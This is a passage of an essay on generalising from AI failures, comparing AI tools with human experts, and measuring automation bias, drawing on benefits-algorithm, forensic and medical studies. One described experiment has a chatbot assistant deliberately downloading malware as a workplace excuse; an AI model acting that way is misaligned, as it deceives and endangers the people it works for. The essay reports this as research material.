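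The third study is better evidence. Some of its 403 participants also read that different states use different contractors, and that the algorithms therefore "share very few similarities". Participants who did not read this gave average ratings of 5.28 for another algorithm and 4.39 for another person. Those who did gave 4.64 and 4.45, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A general dislike of algorithms can't easily explain this result, because the statement gave no reason to like them more. Although the statement came close to telling participants what to answer, they did use information about how alike two products were when they had it, as people should when judging whether one product's failure is evidence about another.

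In another study, participants read that the second algorithm would only assist a person, who would make the final decision. Their average rating was 4.30, compared with 5.39 when the algorithm decided alone. This is weaker support for the explanation, because anyone who expects a person to catch errors would also give a lower rating when the algorithm only assists, even if they thought all algorithms were identical.

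These beliefs could cost people money. In a nationally representative sample, participants who had read about an algorithm's failure said they would be less likely to apply for disability benefits if their own state used an algorithm. On a scale where 7 means unlikely to apply, they averaged 3.15, compared with 2.63 for those who had read about a person's failure. Among parents asked about cash support for families, the averages were 3.97 and 2.93. These figures reflect stated intentions, not actual applications. Even someone with good reason to doubt the algorithm would usually do better to apply, since a wrong decision may be open to appeal and not applying guarantees that they get nothing.

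### Judging all AIs by one

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) studied moral failures and included the comparison missing from the benefits experiments. In the first experiment, with 720 participants, a chatbot or a human assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. In the neutral version, the assistant downloaded ordinary software. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely chatbot assistants in general, or human assistants in general, were to behave immorally.

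The bad behaviour raised the rating of chatbot assistants from 2.74 to 3.93 and that of human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The rise was somewhat larger for chatbots, but the difference was not statistically significant. People therefore judged human assistants by the conduct of one of them, perhaps nearly as much as they did chatbots.

The second experiment, with 684 participants, gave a different result. The researchers named the AI or human assistant Ezal and asked participants about AIs or humans in general. The rating of AIs rose from 2.51 to 3.61 after the AI Ezal misbehaved, while the rating of humans hardly changed after the human Ezal did, going from 4.05 to 4.15.

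Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. A reasonable person might also respond this way, because everyone has met thousands of humans and learns almost nothing new from one more bad one. Most people have far less experience of AI, so a single case should affect their opinion more. Even after reading about the malicious AI, participants still thought AIs were less likely than humans to behave immorally. The two experiments differed in several ways, so we can't tell which change removed the effect for humans, but the broader group is a plausible reason. Comparing "AI" with "people" will make generalisation from AI look stronger than comparing chatbot assistants with human assistants would.

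The patient's inference from a chatbot to a scan reader goes further than any in the benefits experiments, where the second algorithm always did much the same job as the first. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) designed a survey experiment on whether watching one algorithm perform badly makes people avoid unrelated ones. They propose it might do so by lowering people's confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together. If so, the patient could lose confidence in the scan reader without believing it has anything in common with the chatbot. The effect may be small, since in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, even the same assistant's performance on one task did little to change what people expected of it on the next.

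Trust can also spread between parts of a single system. A pilot who sees one gauge fail may distrust only that gauge or the whole panel. Psychologists use the term system-wide trust for cases where people judge all the parts together. Doubting the whole panel makes sense if the gauges share a power supply that may be faulty, but much less sense if the needle on one gauge has stuck. Users of a chatbot that reads documents, searches the web and does arithmetic face the same choice when one of these functions goes wrong, but they usually don't know how the functions are connected.

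### Was the Arkansas algorithm one of a kind?

Longoni and colleagues doubt that government algorithms are much alike, because some agencies build their own and others hire different contractors. The algorithm in their first experiment was real, so we can check whether it was related to any others.

The experiment was based on Lecher's article *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018), which reported that interRAI, a nonprofit coalition of health researchers, designed the Arkansas tool. InterRAI licenses its tools to software companies, and at the time health services in nearly half of US states used them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, also lists interRAI as the alleged developer. According to its entry, the system reportedly contained errors, and small changes in its input could produce wildly different results.

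Tools with the same designer can use different algorithms. For *Calculated Need*, a report by campaigners for universal home care, Osman, Paul and Weil (2025) obtained the rules that five jurisdictions use to decide who qualifies for care at home. All five start from interRAI's home care assessment, a questionnaire of more than 250 questions, which more than 25 states used in 2024. Each jurisdiction then feeds some of the answers into its own algorithm. Nebraska's uses 72 of the questions, while New Jersey's uses 11 plus one that the state wrote itself.

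The researchers took one real person's answers from Missouri and ran them through all five algorithms. The person had heart failure, severe pain and a past stroke, and needed help with dressing and housework. They qualified in Nebraska and in Mississippi, where they scored 87.5 points and needed 50. They did not qualify in New Jersey, in Missouri (9 of the 18 points required) or in Washington, DC (7 of 9). These differences aren't necessarily errors, because each state decides how ill a person must be to qualify. But they show that a shared questionnaire is a poor guide to the decisions based on it.

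Osman and colleagues accuse state agencies of ignoring this when it suits them. Researchers have found that two assessors who interview the same person with interRAI's questionnaire tend to record similar answers. Agencies then treat that success as evidence that their algorithms are reliable too, although other people designed those separately. The assessors' agreement is evidence about the questionnaire, but it doesn't show that a threshold of 18 points is right.

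The experiment asked about Kentucky, which probably had no such algorithm. Navigant's *1915(c) Home and Community-Based Waiver Redesign Assessment Recommendations Report* (2018), written by consultants the state had hired, describes a questionnaire called the Kentucky Home Assessment Tool and several other forms, and recommends that Kentucky introduce an algorithm to set people's care budgets. A participant who expected a Kentucky algorithm to repeat Arkansas's mistake was therefore probably predicting the behavior of a system that did not yet exist and might have come from any developer.

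Tools with different designers can fail for the same reason. Lecher's article also covers Idaho, which built its own formula for care budgets. Around 2011, some people's funding fell by as much as 42%. A court case revealed that the state had thrown away most of its data as flawed and built the formula on the rest. Brant Fries, who designed the Arkansas tool and was then interRAI's president, said that officials there had ignored his advice to introduce it gradually and let staff adjust its results. If states under pressure to save money tend to introduce such tools badly, a failure in one state is evidence about the tools in other states under the same pressure, even if someone else designed them.

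Arkansas replaced its tool with a new system in 2019, but the complaints continued. The Markup (2020) cites the lawyer Kevin De Liban as saying that a new assessment excluded about 30% of people who had previously qualified. A verdict on an old version stops applying to a new one only if the new version removes the cause of the failure, and here the cause may have been the state's policy as much as its software.

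A newer interRAI system has recently led to similar complaints in Nebraska. Nearly 900 people with developmental disabilities lost funding, according to KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026), which summarises an NBC News investigation. One of them is suing the state. According to the National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*, an assessment with the new system cut his funding by 35%, although his condition had not improved.

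The tools in Arkansas and Nebraska both came from interRAI, so someone who had read about Arkansas had reason to worry about Nebraska. But these two cases aren't strong evidence that interRAI's tools usually fail, because journalists and lawyers look into the states where people complain. A cut also doesn't prove an error, since the state may have meant to spend less or the previous assessment may have been generous.

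### Do people overgeneralise?

In the experiments in *Algorithmic Transference*, people expected a second failure more after an algorithm failed than after a person did. The paper's subtitle says that people "overgeneralize" failures of AI, but this difference is a mistake only if one algorithm's failure is no better a guide to the next algorithm than one person's failure is to the next person.

Suppose auditors checked every state and found that 20% of benefits algorithms and 20% of benefits officers get most calculations wrong, but that the rate is 40% among algorithms from a supplier that has failed elsewhere and only 25% among officers with the same training as one who failed. People would then be right to generalise more from algorithms, and might even be doing it too little. If the 40% and 25% were swapped, they would be overgeneralising. Nobody has published such an audit, and an average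 of 5.32 on a seven-point scale couldn't be compared with its percentages.

The limited evidence suggests that algorithms are often more alike than people. Language models share many of their errors, and Wenger and Kenett, quoted by Kim and colleagues, found that models' responses on creative tasks are much more alike than people's. Neither finding is about benefits software, where the similarities vary from case to case. A Nebraskan had more reason than a Kentuckian to generalise from Arkansas. The participants knew nothing about suppliers, so they had to answer about algorithms in general.

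This also affects Longoni and colleagues' suggested remedy of telling the public that government algorithms differ. That message removed the effect in their third study. Ohio and Indiana are now introducing interRAI's system, KFF Health News reports. If officials there said that their algorithm had little in common with those of other states, the message might well reassure residents, but it would leave those who had heard about Nebraska less well informed than before.

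## What a fair comparison with human experts requires

When the patient said that nobody should trust AI with a scan, her brother replied that doctors misread scans too. That is a good reply if she objects to the tool because it sometimes makes mistakes, since the same standard would rule out doctors. But if she thinks the tool makes too many mistakes, he also needs to compare how often each is wrong. A tool that misreads 40% of scans is much worse than a radiologist who misreads 4%, even though both make mistakes.

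Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, defends the sound version of the argument. He uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging a machine or an animal against an inflated idea of what people can do. For instance, when critics dismiss neural networks as black boxes, he replies that human decisions are opaque too. He adds that answering such criticisms doesn't show that networks think like people. Similarly, pointing out that radiologists err removes one objection to an AI tool but doesn't show how accurate the tool is.

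### Making two error rates comparable

To compare the scan reader with radiologists, the hospital needs an error rate for each. The rates are comparable only if:

- both read the same scans;
- both have the same information, such as the patient's age and earlier scans;
- the same standard decides which readings are right;
- the radiologists are typical of those who would otherwise do the work;
- the tool runs as the hospital will run it, with the staff who will act on its output.

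*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people and AI the same instructions, answer format and tools, and comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. That sample makes sense for measuring general ability, but not for judging a tool in a hospital, where the alternative is a radiologist.

The choice of cases can greatly change an error rate. Firearms examiners compare the marks on fired bullets to judge whether they came from the same gun. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) reports that examiners usually err 1% of the time or less on one major company's tests. But on a 2023 test from the same company, they declared a false match in 19.2% of comparisons, excluding one easy bullet. The usual tests are easy by design, and the company's president has acknowledged commercial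 pressure to make them easier. If an AI tool made 10% false matches on the 2023 bullets, its error rate would be ten times the 1% from the usual tests, but only about half the examiners' rate on the same test. The second comparison is fairer, though even the 2023 test varied, because bullets from the same gun had clear marks in some kits and poor ones in others.

Examiners may also answer "inconclusive", as they did in about half of these comparisons. None of the bullets matched, but the company counted "inconclusive" as correct because it was the most common answer. Over a third of the definite answers were wrong. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, hid 51 mock cases among the real ones at a Houston laboratory. The examiners made no false matches and no false exclusions, but they answered "inconclusive" for 31% of the pairs from the same gun and 74% of the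 pairs from different guns. A tool that must answer every time would look worse than examiners who can decline the hardest comparisons.

Developers can also make a tool look better or worse by choosing which experts to compare it with. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires a report to give the number of people tested, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them. For experts, the report must also name their specific fields.

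*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI designs machine-learning experiments, had at least two experts attempt each task and used the best attempt as the human baseline. The better of two experts' attempts would beat one by a third expert of the same kind about two times in three, so a model that matches this baseline is better than a typical expert. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), two people attempted each task, and on most tasks the AI agent did worse than the better of them. Reporting only the weaker attempts would have made the agent look better. The agent was also competing with people who could use an AI coding assistant, which is fair if they would use one at work.

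### How often experts err and disagree

Forensic science has good evidence about expert error because testers can use bullets and fingerprints whose source they know. The error rates from these tests don't apply to radiologists, but the studies show how an average can hide variation.

In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), 156 fingerprint examiners gave 14,224 answers. They declared a false match in 0.2% of comparisons between prints from different people. When the prints came from the same person, they wrongly excluded a match 4.2% of the time and gave no verdict in another third of cases. One examiner made most of the false matches, so the risk to a suspect depended heavily on which examiner compared the prints. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* reports a similar pattern among 173 examiners. About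 80% made no errors on bullets, while the estimated rates for the whole group were 0.7% for false matches and 2.9% for missed ones.

Examiners also disagree about the same evidence. Scurich and Albright describe a study in which examiners judged near-exact plastic copies of the same cartridge cases and still gave significantly different answers. In a study of fingerprint examiners, Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) trace such disagreements partly to the images and partly to the examiners, each of whom has an implicit threshold for how much similarity is enough.

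Nobody who receives an examiner's verdict can inspect that threshold. People who object that an AI tool can't explain its answers may therefore overestimate how well they understand an expert's. They can imagine looking at a scan and noticing a shadow, which may feel like knowing how the radiologist decided. Most people can't imagine being a neural network, so they don't have that feeling about the tool. A radiologist can at least answer questions about her verdict, but her explanation may not describe what led her to it.

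Experts also can't always say how often their field makes mistakes. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes an earlier survey in which 183 forensic examiners estimated how often comparisons of patterns, such as fingerprints, produce false positives. Their answers ranged from "impossible" to 50% of the time, and 79% couldn't name a source for their estimate. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) summarises work by Kahneman and Klein, who found that experts' intuition is valid when their field is regular enough to learn and they have had long practice with feedback. Examiners have plenty of practice, but in real cases they often never learn whether they were right.

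### Recent comparisons of tools with experts

A study by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, published in *Science* in April 2026, meets several of the conditions. It used randomly selected emergency patients, not only the textbook cases common in such research, according to Medical Brief. The AI model was OpenAI's o1-preview. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that two experienced physicians and the model gave diagnoses, and that the model used only the health records and the limited information available to the physicians at the time. The model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and the physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The gap was widest at triage, when the least information was available, according to EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning*.

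This is good evidence that the model could diagnose real patients from their records. It is weaker evidence about physicians in general, because only two took part. The study also compared second opinions, whereas a doctor giving a first opinion can examine the patient and ask questions. But o1-preview dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better.

In October 2026 Microsoft reported a much larger gap. Its system MAI-DxO, in which one model plays five doctors who argue over a diagnosis, solved about 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians who were free to look things up solved about 36%, according to 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report. The physicians were generalists (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*), who would normally call in a specialist for such a patient.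 The result therefore suggests that the system could help generalists with rare diseases, but doesn't show that it beats specialists, or that it beats generalists on ordinary cases.

These comparisons also need a reliable standard of truth. If the standard is an expert's own answer, the expert scores 100% by definition and the tool can never do better. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran into this difficulty in *TheoPhysEval*, which tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied both the problems and the answers, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3.

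The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. The corrected solutions agreed with Astra's, so without that check the researchers would have counted the specialists' errors against Astra.

But a check prompted by disagreement can only raise a tool's score. If Astra and a specialist had made the same mistake, their answers would have agreed and nobody would have looked again. Each agent attempted each problem only once, and only final answers counted. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, warns that a matching number doesn't show that the reasoning behind it is valid. No independent group of physicists took the test, so there is no human score to compare with Astra's 98%. The mistakes in the answer key show only that a human score would probably have been below 100%.

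### The tool alone and the tool in use

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a trial that compared language models working alone with members of the public using them. The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, read about medical situations such as a student's sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They listed conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three models or to a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would at home.

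When the models received the full descriptions, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did about as well as the control group at choosing the right action and worse at naming a relevant condition.

Much of the loss happened in the conversations. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 70% of all conversations, but users included one in only about half as many final answers. Users also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad. Of the conditions they finally listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than the 34.0% of those the models suggested. Sometimes the model was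 at fault, as when two users described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ between August and October 2024. Today's models are far more capable and may be better at asking for missing information, so the trial's percentages can't be used to judge a current chatbot. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better test scores will lead to better results for users, and finding out would take a new trial with people. The trial also had no group that consulted a doctor. In a fair comparison of chatbots with doctors, patients would describe their symptoms to both, since drawing out the relevant facts is part of a doctor's job.

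Experts' results also depend on their tools. CSAFE (2025), a US centre for forensic statistics, describes a test in which fingerprint examiners searched a database for the source of each print. They made no false matches, and when the search returned the right candidate, they missed it only twice. But for 41% of the prints, they concluded that there was no match even though the source was in the database. Nearly all of these failures would have gone unseen if the examiners had only compared pairs of prints given to them.

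### When the lower error rate is the worse choice

Suppose the hospital makes a fair comparison and finds that the tool misreads 4% of scans and its radiologists misread 6%. It should still ask what happens to the errors. Perhaps staff later catch a quarter of the tool's errors, because its reports all look equally confident, and 70% of the radiologists', because they discuss doubtful scans with colleagues. With these made-up figures, 1,000 scans would go like this:

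| Who reads the scans | Errors | Caught later | Never caught | Uncaught error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 40 | 10 | 30 | 3.0% |
| Radiologists | 60 | 42 | 18 | 1.8% |

The tool makes fewer errors, but more of its errors go uncaught. The hospital could catch more of them by checking the tool's reports more carefully. If staff caught 55% of the tool's errors, its uncaught error rate would also be 1.8%.

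The severity of the errors can reverse the result again. Suppose missing a tumour does 50 times as much harm as missing an old rib fracture, and every uncaught error is one or the other. If one of the tool's 30 uncaught errors is a missed tumour, its errors do 79 units of harm (50 + 29). If three of the radiologists' 18 are missed tumours, their errors do 165 units (150 + 15), so the tool is safer. If instead the tool misses three tumours and the radiologists miss one, the totals are 177 for the tool and 67 for the radiologists, so the radiologists are safer. In general, the tool does less total harm only if the radiologists' uncaught errors are on average more than about 1.67 times (30/18) as harmful as its own.

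Escoe, Vanbergen and Irmak (2022) found in *To Err is (Not) Human* that people expect AI to make fewer errors than humans but to be more likely to make a severe one. They studied beliefs rather than actual errors, so a hospital would have to sort its own tool's errors by the harm they do. The hospital should also count the harm caused by waiting. If a radiologist's report takes two weeks and the tool's takes a minute, some patients may be better off with the tool, even if it is less accurate.

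### When a second opinion helps

The hospital could also have the tool and a radiologist read every scan separately. Suppose each scan needs a yes or no answer, and a senior radiologist settles disagreements and is right 90% of the time. When the tool and the first radiologist are both wrong, they agree, so the error goes uncorrected.

If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.04 × 0.06 = 0.24% of scans. If the same scans tend to mislead both, the figure is higher. The table gives the results for 1,000 scans, before any later checks:

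| How the errors overlap | Both wrong | They disagree | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only by chance | 2.4 | 95.2 | 11.9 |
| The radiologist makes half of the tool's errors too | 20 | 60 | 26 |
| The radiologist makes all of the tool's errors too | 40 | 20 | 42 |

The tool alone would make 40 errors. A second opinion removes about 70% of them if the errors are independent and about a third if half of them overlap. In the last row, the second opinion slightly increases the number of errors, because the two readers disagree only when the tool is right, and the senior radiologist sometimes overrules the tool.

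In the fingerprint study, no second examiner repeated a false match, but examiners repeated 15% of the wrong exclusions. A second examiner is therefore a better safeguard against false matches than against missed matches. A second AI tool may be a poorer safeguard than a person, since language models make many of the same errors.

Errors also overlap when the second reader knows what the first one said. Scurich and Albright cite a study of real firearms cases in which the odds of a disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. This suggests that many of the agreements in the non-blind checks were not independent, though the study can't show that the blind checks were more accurate, because nobody knew the truth in those cases. For the same reason, the radiologist should read the scan before seeing the tool's answer, especially if she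 tends to defer to it.

### Whether expertise travels

"Doctors" is nearly as broad a class as "AI". A radiologist's skill with chest X-rays is weak evidence of how well she would advise on drug interactions, and neither skill is much evidence of how sound her views on economics are. Patients can judge from her licence and specialist training roughly which questions she is competent to answer, but she can still offer opinions on others.

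Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, calls experts trespassers when they pass judgment in a field where they lack competence. He argues that expertise requires having enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret it. Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could cure colds and treat diseases. Medical researchers tested this and found no such effects.

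An expert who trespasses on another field might say in defence that the field has no relevant evidence, that her own evidence already settles the question, or that her skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks experts can seldom justify any of these claims. He bases his case against the last one on experiments about learning. In one, boys shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the target's depth changed. In another, people who had solved a puzzle framed in medical terms failed to solve the same puzzle when it was about warfare. Skills can carry over, but people often don't see that two problems have the same structure. Ballantyne therefore wants experts to show a track record in the new field, just as a classical pianist who claims to play bebop should demonstrate it by playing some.

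Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that "trespassers", people who make judgments outside their own field, can appeal to relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they add that a justified trespasser must know when to defer, and to whom. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, quotes Mikkel Gerken, who wants experts to qualify what they say outside their field when listeners might take it for expert testimony.

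A scan reader's stated purpose limits it roughly as a specialism limits a doctor. A general-purpose chatbot has no limit that clear. Its developer may publish a model card, a document describing the model and its tests. But *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) points out that these cards may give little detail about how the developer ran the tests and can be hard for outsiders to understand. A model card also does not stop the chatbot from answering questions on subjects that nobody tested. A chatbot could follow Gerken's rule and warn users when a question is beyond its competence, but only if it could recognise such questions. The model that estimated its own chances of solving open conjectures was far too confident.

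Claiming expertise in many fields is also a weaker sign of unreliability in a chatbot than in a person. People need years to learn a field, so someone who claims to have mastered ten is probably wrong about most of them. Astra solved 49 of the 50 physics problems, which came from 11 areas, though Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. Dismissing a chatbot's drug advice merely because the chatbot also answers legal questions would be a mistake.

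Ballantyne's demand for a track record applies to the chatbot as much as to Pauling, and to some extent to experts working in their own field. Scurich and Albright point out that credentials alone don't predict performance well enough. The patient can reasonably ask her hospital how often the tool and the radiologists have each misread scans like hers.

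## Automation bias and how it is measured

Suppose the hospital tells the patient that the tool misreads 4% of scans like hers and that the hospital's radiologists misread 6%. She still can't tell how often radiologists who have seen the tool's answer will be wrong. They might catch most of the tool's errors, or they might adopt errors they would not have made alone. People show automation bias when they accept a tool's wrong answer instead of checking it, or when they miss something because the tool didn't flag it. This bias is hard to measure because someone who follows every answer from a good tool looks much like someone who has checked them all.

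### Errors of commission and omission

Psychologists studied automation bias in flight simulators in the 1990s, when cockpit computers were taking over tasks such as diagnosing faults. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A pilot makes an error of commission when she follows incorrect directions from the computer, for example by shutting down a healthy engine after a false fire warning. She makes an error of omission when she fails to act because the computer gave no warning, for example during an engine fire that it didn't detect.

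By their definition, these errors count as automation bias only when the machine's cue serves as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A pilot who checks every instrument and is still misled has not shown automation bias.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Researchers reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check for an engine fire in five other ways. When the alerting system falsely announced a fire, nearly all of them shut down an engine. This is strong evidence of automation bias, because the pilots could have used the other indicators to discover that the message was false. But shutting down one healthy engine out of four does much less harm than ignoring a real fire, so a pilot who doubted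 the message might still have obeyed it.

Errors of omission are harder to attribute to an automated aid, because people also overlook things when they work without one. The study *Automation* addressed this problem by comparing performance on the same events with and without an aid. The aid caused people to miss events that it failed to report, but on all other events, people with the aid did modestly better than people without it.

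A small study of breast screening had a similar design. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that ten screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. With the prompts, readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

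The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the result measures the harm when the tool fails, not its overall effect. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of the overall effect, with about 106,000 women. Readers supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard system of two readers. Readers can therefore find more cancers overall with a tool even if it makes them more likely to overlook the ones it misses.

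### Why agreement does not prove bias

Suppose two doctors each use a tool on 100 cases, and the tool is right on 90. Both doctors agree with it 80 times. The first accepts 80 of its right answers and none of its wrong ones, so she gets 90 cases right, including the ten that the tool got wrong. The second accepts 72 right answers and eight wrong ones, and gets 74 cases right. They agree with the tool equally often, but only the second follows its wrong advice.

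To tell them apart, researchers count right and wrong advice separately. Let *a* be the share of right advice that a person accepts and *b* the share of wrong advice that they accept. Reliance is perfectly appropriate when *a* is 100% and *b* is 0. People over-rely on the tool when *b* is high and under-rely on it when *a* is low. The difference *a* − *b* measures how well the person tells right advice from wrong. It is 89 points for the first doctor and zero for the second, who accepts 80% of the tool's answers whether they are right or not. If each question has two possible answers and the tool is right in a share *p* of cases, the person's final answer is right in a share *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) of cases.

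*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test four ways of presenting AI advice. In the study, 240 adults in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of used cars, judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. The AI's overall verdict was right for 75% of the cars. One group saw only that verdict. A second also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone, a third saw the verdict with an explanation, and a fourth saw all of these.

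| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference (points) | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 | 61.8% |
| Verdict and separate assessments | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 | 63.1% |
| Verdict and explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 | 63.9% |
| Verdict, separate assessments and explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 | 66.9% |

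Participants with the fullest display made better decisions than those who saw only the verdict, but they were hardly any better at telling right advice from wrong. They followed more of both, which helped because most of the advice was right. If the acceptance rates stayed the same but the AI were right less than about 47% of the time, the fullest display would make decisions worse. A company that tested its display only with an accurate AI would miss this.

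Someone who accepted every verdict from the AI would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of the four groups, but participants had no way of knowing it was that accurate. They followed wrong advice in about 15% of all decisions and rejected right advice in about 21%, so under-reliance caused more errors than over-reliance.

Seeing separate assessments of the photographs and the technical details affected participants' decisions only when the two assessments agreed. Participants then followed the AI's advice more often, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate in those cases. This mistake was reasonable, because agreement between two sources is usually some evidence that they are right. Ignoring a visible conflict between the assessments was less reasonable.

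Under-reliance can be harmful in medicine too. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians might have scored much higher by copying its answers. The trial didn't measure whether they rejected good suggestions or asked the wrong questions.

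Even the share of wrong advice that people follow overstates automation bias, because they would have made some of the same mistakes alone. If a radiologist would misread 30% of a set of difficult scans alone, and accepts the tool's misreading on 50% of them, the tool accounts for only 20 of those 50 percentage points. Every participant in the car experiment saw AI advice, so the experiment can't measure how often they would have made the same mistakes without it.

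### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers wrote a suggested category for each image and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

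| Experience | Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the study.

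These are very large drops, but they don't measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. The researchers acknowledged this limitation, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists is consistent with different amounts of harm. If they would have been right 60% of the time alone, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have been right only 40% of the time, correct suggestions raised it by about 40 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 20.

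The experiment also misled the radiologists at the start, because the first ten suggestions were all correct, while 30% of those in the main set were wrong. A tool with that error rate would get its first ten right only about 3% of the time, so the radiologists had some reason to trust the system more than it deserved. Sánchez adds that tools in clinical use have far lower error rates and that no patient's care depended on these readings. The results are good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but a hospital couldn't use them to predict how many cancers its own staff would miss.

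In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in the blood vessels, on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in only seven of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 without the AI to 14 with it, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

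So the false alarms changed the inexperienced readers' judgement. But these readers had found something suspicious in 11 of the 30 readings without AI. Without that comparison, all 23 of their suspicious ratings would have looked like agreement with the false alarm, when the AI accounted for only about 12. The very experienced readers' resistance is encouraging, but it is based on 30 readings, and accuracy fell among the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment.

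### What a comparison group can show

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included training in how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary medical resources. For half the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. About 70% of participants in both groups looked at the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician.

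Physicians offered error-free suggestions scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered suggestions that contained errors in half the cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the cases with error-free suggestions, the gap on the other cases was about twice as large.

The comparison group received correct AI advice, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. If physicians would have scored 75% without AI, correct suggestions raised their score by about ten points and the flawed set lowered it by less than two. If they would have scored 84% without AI, harm from the flawed set accounts for nearly all of the gap. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities, though either would matter to a patient whose doctor received the wrong suggestion.

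Another objection is that the trial doesn't isolate a bias towards machines, because wrong information from any source can damage reasoning. A physician who read the same wrong diagnosis in a colleague's letter might have done just as badly. To find out, researchers would have to give another group the same wrong diagnoses and attribute them to a human colleague.

| Wrong AI advice compared with | What the difference measures |
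|---|---|
| Right AI advice | Harm from the wrong advice plus the lost benefit of right advice |
| No advice | Harm from the wrong advice |
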